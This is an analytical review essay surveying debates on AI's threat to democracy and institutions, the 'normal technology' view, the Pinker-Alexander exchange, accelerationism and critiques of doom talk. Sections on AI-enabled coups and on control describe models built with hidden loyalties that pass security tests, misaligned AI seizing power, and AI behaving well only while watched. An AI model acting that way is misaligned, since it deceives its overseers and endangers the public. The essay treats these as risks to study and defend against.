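Schroeder and colleagues supply the best evidence against their own argument. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a propaganda campaign on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues answer that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and that human staff are expensive and slow to adapt. But this answer assumes that the agency's main difficulty was producing enough good posts. If the harder part was reaching people who might change their minds, cheaper posts help much less. AI swarms are supposed to solve that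 problem by joining communities and staying in them, but the article gives no example of a swarm that swayed an electorate.

This objection is weaker against the argument about distrust, which requires only that people believe bots are everywhere, not that the bots persuade anyone. Platforms have some reason to prevent such distrust, since they would lose money if users gave up on them, but fake accounts also inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Making every user prove their identity would deter bots but endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who need anonymity. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify their identity and then post anonymously.

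### Leaving decisions to machines

In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Andrew Sorota, head of research at the office of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, worries that representative democracy has taught citizens to vote every few years and leave everything else to politicians and experts. He calls this habit, which is older than computers, a "paradigm of deference". AI fits easily into that arrangement because it seems neutral and handles complexity that puts most people off.

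In Sorota's account, an agency with a backlog and a tight budget brings in an algorithm to advise its staff. The advice becomes the default and eventually the rule. Officials can still formally overrule it, but they rarely do, partly because their employer discourages it and partly because they have forgotten how to judge a case themselves. Citizens then have nobody to argue with. Making the system explain itself would not help much, because its decisions would still be imposed on them. Some people get used to not being asked, until elections "merely reshuffle the supervisory committee overseeing an automated empire". Others become resentful and turn to conspiracy theories or demagogues.

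This can happen without superintelligence, or even a chatbot. Sorota's main example is the Dutch government's automated monitoring of welfare benefits, which led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families. The safeguard that fails is officials' willingness to use discretion and citizens' willingness to demand it. Kulveit and colleagues, who described gradual disempowerment, expect people to lose influence because institutions no longer need them. Sorota expects people to lose it through lack of practice, which they could reverse more easily.

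Albania seems to have gone further than the Netherlands. In September 2025 its prime minister announced that an AI avatar called Diella would choose the government's private suppliers, a process that handles more than $1 billion a year and has long attracted corruption. Schmidt and Sorota, in *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, called this the first real step towards "algocracy", or government by algorithm. They objected that algorithms can improve efficiency but cannot choose between competing values. The Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* treats Diella more as a spectacle than a reform, and cites a description of it as "avatar democracy". If that is right, Albania is poor evidence that AI governs anyone. It may still be a warning, since officials are harder to hold responsible when they make decisions behind an avatar.

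The historian Jill Lepore makes a similar argument in her 2026 book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*. According to the Hebrew article *Democracy in Danger* (Blizovsky, 2026), she thinks the artificial state is unfinished but parts of its foundation already exist. She compares some of Silicon Valley's political ideas to those of the Technocracy movement of the 1930s, whose members wanted to replace democratic institutions with scientific management of society. That movement faded, so the public does not always accept such proposals.

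Sorota's other evidence is weak. He cites a Pew study that found people open fewer links when Google shows an AI summary above its search results, but this doesn't show that they would give up self-government. He also compares the danger to the Soviet Union, where he says many citizens struggled to take part in public life when Mikhail Gorbachev opened it up in the 1980s. But those citizens had lived under a state that punished dissent, which is a much stronger reason for passivity than convenience.

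The political scientist Henry Farrell raises a more basic objection about what democracy is. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, he argues that real democracies consist of people struggling over power and resources, and that the best hope for democracy is to keep that struggle peaceful and fairly productive. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay he wrote with Hahrie Han, criticizes scholars for concentrating on deliberation. On this view, citizens can leave many decisions to experts or software and still live in a democracy, as long as they can organize and win when it matters. The Dutch scandal supports Farrell as much as Sorota. It helped bring down the government in 2021, so the public could still punish those responsible, although far too late for the families.

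Sorota accepts that AI "will not, by itself, extinguish or redeem democracy". He predicts a decline that people can avoid, and he wants governments to use AI to involve more citizens in decisions. His argument is convincing as a warning about particular systems whose decisions nobody can appeal, but less convincing as an account of a whole society losing its political will, given the opposition to data centres.

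### Courts, universities and the press

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, make the most sweeping claim. *How AI Destroys Institutions* calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law or education, not an organization such as a particular court or school. Journalism is an institution because journalists share a commitment to the truth, and a newspaper loses its standing if it refuses to print corrections.

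The decay starts with a loss of expertise. An employer who is short of money will use AI when it seems good enough to replace someone's judgement. Staff then get less practice, and nobody passes on the unwritten knowledge that employees usually learn from each other. For example, a court that used AI for its junior clerks' research would save money at first, then find years later that fewer of its staff knew how to do the work. The remaining staff also have to spend their time finding the AI's mistakes.

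Automation also removes the points where someone might have stopped to object. Hartzog and Silbey think that conflict and reflection help institutions adapt, so an institution that runs more smoothly can become worse at adapting. People who deal with software instead of colleagues also lose the personal ties that make it possible to argue in good faith. Professional self-policing then fails, because it depends on having enough skilled people who know and answer to one another.

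Hartzog and Silbey say all this happens when people use AI as its makers intend. They predict destruction rather than decline but give no date, saying only that AI gives an institution "a half-life".

The evidence is much weaker than the claim. It includes a 2025 study in which researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people about their use of AI at work. Those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically. As Blizovsky points out, this was a correlation between people's own reports, so it does not prove that AI weakened anyone's thinking. It is even weaker evidence that a court or university would fail. According to Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors review new scholarship, public trust in institutions has fallen year after year. Some of the damage that people blame on AI may therefore have other causes. Hartzog and Silbey acknowledge that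 removing AI would not necessarily repair these institutions.

They also argue that AI "can only look backwards", because it depends on knowledge that already exists. This is a fair criticism of software that uses old cases to predict who will commit fraud, since such predictions fail when circumstances change, but it poorly describes the models behind the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admired the paper but wanted "Generative" added to its title, because the critique applies to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI.

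The paper's central difficulty is showing that the harm comes from the technology's design. Hartzog and Silbey discuss a proposal by the researchers Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson for using AI safely in a bureaucracy. It would keep a named human accountable for each decision, make sure staff could check the AI's work, and leave AI out wherever it would make the organization less legitimate. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people under pressure to make money or finish quickly will weaken such rules. That is often true, but it is a problem with incentives more than design, and incentives can change. Their claim that AI would do serious harm "even in its most optimal deployments" is the least supported part of their case.

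Hartzog and Silbey have identified a real way for institutions to weaken, and a hospital or court that replaced all its trainees with AI would be foolish to ignore it. But one of their own footnotes gives good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable, because it describes an institution that resisted. Companies that sold legal databases offered law schools cheap access on condition that the schools trained students to use their products. Legal academics responded by building free public databases of the law and helping others copy them.

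### Coups without soldiers

A coup needs soldiers to seize key buildings and civil servants to keep the country running for the new rulers. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection and allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy.

A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military robots, which would pass security tests and later turn on the government. A few people with sole access to the best AI could use its superhuman skill at hacking, strategy and weapons design to increase their power until nobody could stop them. An elected leader could use the same methods to stay in office after losing an election.

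Today's systems could not do this. Replacing an army would take AI that can do almost everything soldiers and commanders do, and the plan based on sole access would take AI that is better than human experts in several fields, but neither requires superintelligence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a collapse of democracy that could happen quickly, rather than a decline. They do not treat it as inevitable, and propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers and that developers check their models for secret loyalties.

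People disagree about whether AI favours this kind of concentration. Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, thinks AI inherently tends toward centralization. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) calls AI "a power-enhancing technology" that will help people who want more democracy as well as those who want less. The coup argument can still hold even if AI helps both sides in general, because a coup requires only one group with a large enough lead.

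The strongest reply is that people would have to give up their power to refuse while they still had it. Generals, judges and legislators will see an automated army coming, and they can insist that no single person commands it. This safeguard works fairly well against a leader who replaces soldiers openly, unless a foreign threat persuades everyone to hurry. Secret loyalties are harder to stop this way, because nobody would know there was anything to refuse. The best protection against them is the staff of AI companies, who have shown that they will speak out. But a company whose AI did most of its research would need fewer staff, so fewer people could discover a plot.

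The plotters would also need AI that stays loyal to them. A reader on LessWrong argued that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI to seize power on their behalf, which would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. If MIRI is right that developers cannot give an AI the goals they choose, would-be dictators can't either, and a coup would probably end in an AI takeover. Solving alignment would remove this obstacle to a coup.

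### Building superintelligence without asking

Critics of the AI companies also make a moral charge that would hold even if superintelligence turned out well or the companies never managed to build it. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, which appeared four days before Coxon's resignation, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that the companies are already behaving undemocratically, because they have never asked the public whether to build a technology that they say will transform everyone's life and might end it. Torres calls this "a form of tyranny".

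Torres imagines a fertilizer company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop it, whatever benefits the company promised. The comparison works because the heads of AI companies have said similar things about their own products. However, Amodei gave a 25% chance of a very bad outcome, which Torres exaggerates into a 25% chance that AI will kill everyone.

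The companies have also made promises about democracy. In 2016 Sam Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board, but OpenAI never set up such elections. Farrell has complained that a later scheme for public participation would be non-binding unless OpenAI decided otherwise. Amodei says his essays constantly stress that AI needs to be governed by "legitimate democratic processes". Lovely considers such governance incompatible with what Amodei's company is trying to build.

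Torres agrees that the public would probably vote to end the whole project, and cites a 2026 Pew survey. Half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. These results are strong evidence of unease, but Pew did not ask whether the project should end. Many people who worry about a technology want the government to regulate it, and many of them still use it at work.

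Defenders of the companies can point out that nobody voted on the printing press, electricity or the internet either. In a representative democracy, people consent to new technology through the laws their representatives pass or decline to pass, and Congress could ban the development of superintelligence but has not. This argument works well for ordinary products, whose dangers legislators can deal with as they appear, but it is weaker for a technology that its own makers say could cause irreversible harm, because a law passed afterwards would be useless. The argument also doesn't cover most of the people at risk. Torres mentions Bolivia and Norway, whose citizens have no vote in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

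## The case that AI is manageable and doom is exaggerated

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the history of electricity is a good guide to what AI will do. *AI as Normal Technology*, their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why. It predicts almost the opposite of *AI 2027*, which came out in the same month. On this "normal-technology view", AI will transform the economy over decades, and people can stay in control of it by ordinary means. Narayanan and Kapoor still think AI could bring heavy job losses in some occupations, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding (a measured decline in free elections, civil liberties or limits on rulers). If they are right about the technology, these dangers matter far more than extinction.

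The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the doom scenarios because he thinks they misunderstand intelligence. Accelerationists think the greater danger is developing AI too slowly.

### Why AI may spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's route from laboratory to economy into stages. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in the first does little to speed up the last. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. People who build simple apps with the editor are early adopters, and society will have adapted when software is tailored to each user.

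Electric generators had almost no visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in early figures for generative AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using it, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

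AI is adopted even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. Caution also limits how quickly AI can learn. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar cycle of practice and improvement because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing.

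These examples are persuasive about hospitals and roads, but the 2024 survey is now old, and the software industry has moved much faster. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic. On the normal-technology view, software should adopt AI fastest, because programmers can easily test code and undo most mistakes. But the software industry also builds AI, which is a problem for that view.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, beginning with slow diffusion and the speed limits on progress. A LessWrong essay, *AI is not normal technology*, instead objects to their reasoning. It grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because the dispute is over whether AI will one day do work that earlier technologies left to people. Electricity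 took forty years to spread, but it needed people to redesign factories around it.

### Capability and power

MIRI argues that AI far more capable than people would also be far more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this step. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they point out that people have gained it mostly through tools and knowledge. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so they think it should be compared with people who are using AI. They doubt that AI would be more intelligent than such people in any useful sense.

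Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they want to stop AI systems from acquiring power. Pessimists expect a sufficiently capable system to acquire power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow from engineering and computer security, proposing that an AI system have access only to what its task requires, that its actions be reversible where possible, and that automatic circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a limit. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without checking them or make the firm slower than a less careful competitor.

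Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will mostly keep people in charge, since badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. Kulveit and colleagues, who described gradual disempowerment, expect market forces to reduce human control. Both could be right at different times, because a firm has reason to pay for supervision while AI makes more mistakes than its supervisors, and to drop it once supervision makes the results worse. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess.

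In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make two testable predictions: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Existing persuasion tests usually ask people to give up very little. In one study, some tests required no sacrifice and others only a small one, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. If AI clearly beat trained teams at either task, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that human ability is already near the limit.

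"AI as Normal Technology" discusses misalignment using the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. The paper gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it important work. The paper argues that organizations hand over responsibility in steps, so a system without common sense would fail at an early one.

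This argument applies to an AI that misunderstands its orders, but the AI in MIRI's argument understands them and behaves well because it knows that people are watching. Passing the early steps would therefore show that it is competent but not what its motives are. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it lying, and they want defences outside the model in case both fail. They give good reasons to expect developers to catch many deceptive systems, but much less reason to think that these methods will keep working as the systems improve, which is what MIRI doubts.

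### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help find out. They think it resembles the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because no measurement now could reveal what governments will do in a crisis.

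But a speculative risk in this sense may not be small. Before it was measured, the asteroid could also have been heading for a city. The definition supports funding research soon, but it is a weak reason to rank misalignment last.

They also reject the use of P(doom) in policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has neither a record of similar cases nor a precise model. Estimates therefore differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that governments should instead choose measures that still do some good, or at least no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove false.

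This leads Narayanan and Kapoor to prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working, over "nonproliferation", or limiting who can have powerful AI. For example, a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for a sales campaign or a theft, so restricting the model either blocks honest users or fails to stop the thief. Spam filters and secure browsers work in both cases. Similarly, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used AI.

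They object to restriction for two main reasons. Too many organizations know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. Restriction would also leave society dependent on a few companies' models, so a single flaw or theft could do enormous damage. Computer worms spread so widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

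The journalist Derek Thompson accepted most of Kapoor and Narayanan's economics but thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation. They answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harm that has not happened yet, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and AI has no equivalent ingredient to control. They also recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, sought secret access to private messages and criminally investigated a programmer. It later backed down, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

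In the reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their argument about slow diffusion applies to jobs and growth but not to misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to change. Neither would an AI that had turned against people. The forty years that factories took to adapt to electricity therefore give no reassurance about a takeover, and preventing one depends entirely on the defences.

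Those defences are weak. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI-assisted hacking, and that the US government has a poor record on resilience. Building resilience requires Congress and many agencies to cooperate, which is harder than restricting a few companies. They argue that Washington should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is good advice but hard to rely on if dangerous systems are coming soon. In the original essay they also admit that some of the measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

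### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has been sceptical of AI catastrophe since at least his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined and instead set out his arguments in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander answered them in October, and Pinker replied at length in November.

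Pinker's first argument is that pessimists treat intelligence as a single scale of power. They place animals, dull humans, clever humans and AI on it in that order, then extend it to something that knows everything. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others. He adds that it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only through observation and experiment.

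Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument does not require anything so grand. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will eventually surpass humans. He expects progress to level off at some point, but says nobody has a convincing reason to think it will do so just below the human level. He adds that Pinker has doubted further improvement since GPT-2, and that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

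Alexander also defends the idea of general intelligence with evidence from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. Across generations of AI, the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in each.

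Alexander and Pinker do disagree about whether intelligence is general, and Alexander has the stronger argument. His comparison of AI generations is less conclusive than the animal studies, because each generation has had more computing power and data than the last, which would raise most scores together. It is still evidence against the idea that AI's abilities are unrelated. Pinker's point about uneven abilities also holds, since a system can be very strong on average and still have odd gaps. But an AI that excelled at hacking and biology would be dangerous even if it were bad at other things.

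The evidence about *g* has no bearing on the second half of Pinker's argument, that knowledge comes only from observation and experiment. Reasoning alone can't show how a new drug affects patients. This is the part that Narayanan and Kapoor have developed most fully, and it is a better reason to doubt a sudden takeover than any argument about the meaning of "intelligence". However, the need for experiments would slow an AI's progress without limiting how capable it could eventually become. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow a superintelligence down but still expects it to win.

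Pinker's November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), discusses the ending of *AI 2027* and Alexander's estimate of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI wipes out humanity. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary written in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker's dismissal of such figures as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also awards Pinker a point for treating intelligence as a mechanism rather than an elixir.

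Pinker is right that nobody calculated these odds from data. However, Alexander's main argument does not depend on a precise number, and anyone who calls a scenario "preposterous" is also judging its probability to be close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor make the complaint more carefully, because they conclude that the risk is unknown rather than negligible.

The two sides come closest to talking past each other when they discuss an AI's motives. In his September letter, Pinker calls most doom scenarios preposterous, "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser that consumes our bodies as raw materials". He is responding to a real argument, since MIRI does argue that a superintelligence could put human bodies to other uses. But the danger in *AI 2027* comes from an AI whose goals drifted during training, which his ridicule of the paperclip maximiser does not address.

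The editor's introduction to Pinker's essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his earlier remark that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that natural selection gave some male primates an urge to dominate, and that intelligence doesn't require one. Pessimists mostly agree, but they argue that instrumental convergence would lead an AI to gather power even without such an urge. Pinker's argument would defeat only the prediction that AI will be ambitious by nature, which few pessimists make. Developers train AI on human writing, so it might also pick up some of that primate psychology.

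In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker also accuses pessimists of laying out a chain of abstract steps and "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". This objection applies to MIRI's argument, which depends on all four of its premises. It is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which requires neither hidden goals nor a sudden leap in ability.

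Still, Pinker and Alexander disagree less in practice than their quarrel suggests. Robbins observes that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate but not ban it.

### What delay would cost

Accelerationists argue that delaying better AI is harmful because people die of diseases it might have helped cure and stay poorer than they need to be. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cause preventable deaths, which he compared to murder.

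The accelerationist case cannot show that fear of AI is exaggerated, because it depends on assuming so. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean that roughly 0.75% of the world's population died who could have been saved. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade could easily think that a well-used year would achieve that, while someone who puts the whole risk at one in a thousand should not wait at all. Pessimists also have to show that the extra year would make people safer and not merely postpone the danger.

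Waiting would also mean losing fewer than 60 million lives a year. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, point out that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. They ask how to speed up testing, for example with computer simulation. Faster trials would save lives with the AI that already exists, and work on them could continue during a pause on new frontier models. A pause would likewise sacrifice less economic growth if the main obstacle to growth is that firms have not yet learned to use existing AI.

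Accelerationists also argue that if the United States slows down, China or another adversary will take the lead. *AI is not normal technology* makes a version of this argument, based on the view that AI is extraordinarily powerful. It says the West must keep control over the direction of the technology and must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their means of attack. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that view of AI, but they also want defenders to have strong AI. Google, for instance, has used language models to find security flaws in open-source software before attackers do.

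Pessimists reply that a lead is worthless if the winner cannot control what it has built, as happens in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. Those who want to slow down usually want rival countries to slow down together, which avoids the accelerationists' objection only if each country can verify that the others are doing so.

Another reason for doubt is that adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. If AI progresses steadily, a lead of a few months is useful but hardly decisive. It could be decisive only if AI suddenly started improving itself very fast. Developers would also have the least time to make AI safe in that situation, so the case for fearing the race grows stronger along with the case for racing. This makes it hardest for the accelerationists most impressed by AI's power to explain why they are not pessimists.

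### Common ground with *AI 2027*

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay for Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points on which they agree. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought them together after a workshop where he and others had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

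The most important point of agreement depends on "strong AGI", which the essay defines as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if someone builds and deploys it within the next decade, nothing about the result will be normal.

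They also expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly by 2027 or 2028, while still failing at everyday jobs. None of them would be very surprised if AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently at the start of that year. The solution of Navier–Stokes is already hard to reconcile with the last prediction, if mathematics counts as science. Both camps had underestimated how fast AI would advance.

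The two camps agree on more policy than one would expect from their public quarrel. Both say that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They agree that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also agree that companies should have to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, that whistleblowers need protection, and that governments need enough experts of their own to follow developments. Both think AI's spread through the economy is generally good, and that a rapid jump in ability could be catastrophic if a company kept it secret.

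Their remaining disagreements are mostly about what happens later.

| Crux | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Where strong AGI would come from | AI companies, more likely than not within a decade | A long feedback loop with the real world, not a laboratory |
| What happens when AI automates AI research | Progress accelerates dramatically | Bottlenecks outside the laboratory still hold it back |
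| What high benchmark scores reveal | Some are important evidence about automated research | Little about whether AI can do the actual job |
| When AI stops failing at simple tasks | Probably within ten years | Probably much later |
| Whether controls can replace alignment | Only for weaker systems | Controls can do much of the work |
| What is left for people to do | Very little that strong AGI could not do better | Many jobs, for at least 50 years |

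The second row matters most because its answer largely settles the others. Simple arithmetic explains why each side finds its own view obvious. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the work of AI research and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. Research then runs 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. The speedup is at most twofold when AI automates half the work, tenfold at 90%, and a hundredfold at 99%. Until nearly all the work is automated, the remaining tasks limit the overall speed, which is why both camps expect only moderate acceleration at first. Near full automation, each further step makes an enormous difference, and *AI 2027* expects AI to complete those steps.

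Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the remaining share will shrink to almost nothing, because part of it lies outside the laboratory. Research needs chips, electricity and, for many purposes, data that come only from using AI in the world. In a passage that Asterisk quotes in a footnote, they say improving AI's technical design cannot remove these obstacles. They add that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI does come to improve itself.

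The obstacles are real but vary by ability. AI cannot learn to run a hospital well without experience in hospitals. It may need far less real-world contact to improve at mathematics, programming or hacking, where a computer can check most of the results. A jump confined to those fields would leave most jobs untouched for years but still be very dangerous, because attackers can use hacking ability immediately. The joint essay does not separate these cases, although much of the argument about takeover depends on the distinction.

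### The normal-technology view after the advances of 2026

Many people disappointed by GPT-5 in August 2025 took a new interest in the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange. In September 2025 they wrote on their blog, AI as Normal Technology, that these readers had possibly misunderstood the thesis, which they described as "almost tautological". By the same reasoning, a run of spectacular models does not refute the thesis.

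In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers in Seoul in July that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improving AI. He said he took self-improvement seriously but was not losing much sleep over it, and that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically and hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI. He also insisted that he was no AI sceptic and ranked the technology with the industrial revolution.

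This claim is narrower than the one in the original essay, where Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument for slow impact would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Treating self-improvement as a possible exception makes the view easier to defend, but people whose main fear is self-improvement, including Coxon and nearly every other pessimist, can no longer take reassurance from it.

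In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani founded STABL, a non-profit that will study AI's self-improvement directly, as well as its effects on work and institutions. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly. They place themselves between two groups. The first, which they say includes many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, thinks superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. The second wants to protect existing institutions from change. As an example of the second, Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are already safer than human drivers.

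They also think AI researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and AI has improved rapidly at those. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended work, in which somebody has to decide what is worth investigating and whether the result means anything. When they had the best available AI agents write research papers on AI, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

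That result is better evidence than a benchmark score because the test is close to the actual job. It also fits with AI's success in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. But it covers only the agents of mid-2026, and full automation would require AI to be good only at the kind of research that makes better AI. Much of that work produces a number that a computer can check, such as a measure of how well a new model performs. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If expert reviewers start accepting the papers, it will be much harder to treat the exception Narayanan allowed for in Seoul as a distant possibility.

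## The case that talk of doom serves the AI industry

Many critics of the pessimists care more about who gains from warnings that AI could kill everyone than about whether it could. After Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, they argued that such warnings advertise the industry's products, distract from the harm AI does now, and encourage rules that shut out competitors. Writers often make all three claims at once. Tenbarge (2026), for example, described apocalyptic talk in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* as a proven way to build hype and influence regulation while everyone else suffers from AI pollution and disinformation.

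The claim that AI companies talk of doom to distract legislators needs different evidence from the claim that they do it to shut out competitors. The two claims also partly conflict, because a company trying to distract legislators wants to be left alone, but shutting out competitors requires legislators to pass laws.

### Warnings as advertising

The claim that talk of doom works as advertising for AI was already common in 2023. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused Sam Altman of "panic marketing" and compared OpenAI with Facebook. Critics had once warned that Facebook could manipulate whole electorates, and the idea of a machine that can persuade anyone of anything appeals to advertisers.

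Lee Vinsel, of Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps to sell it. Richard Seymour applied it to Coxon's warning in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), although he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Serazio, a communications professor at Boston College, makes the same concession in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that companies planning trillion-dollar share offerings have to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. In his view, the warnings therefore help the sale, "intentional or not".

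In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, James O'Sullivan focuses on investors. He argues that a company that might be building humanity's last invention doesn't have to justify its valuation with ordinary profits. He thinks this helps explain why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI.

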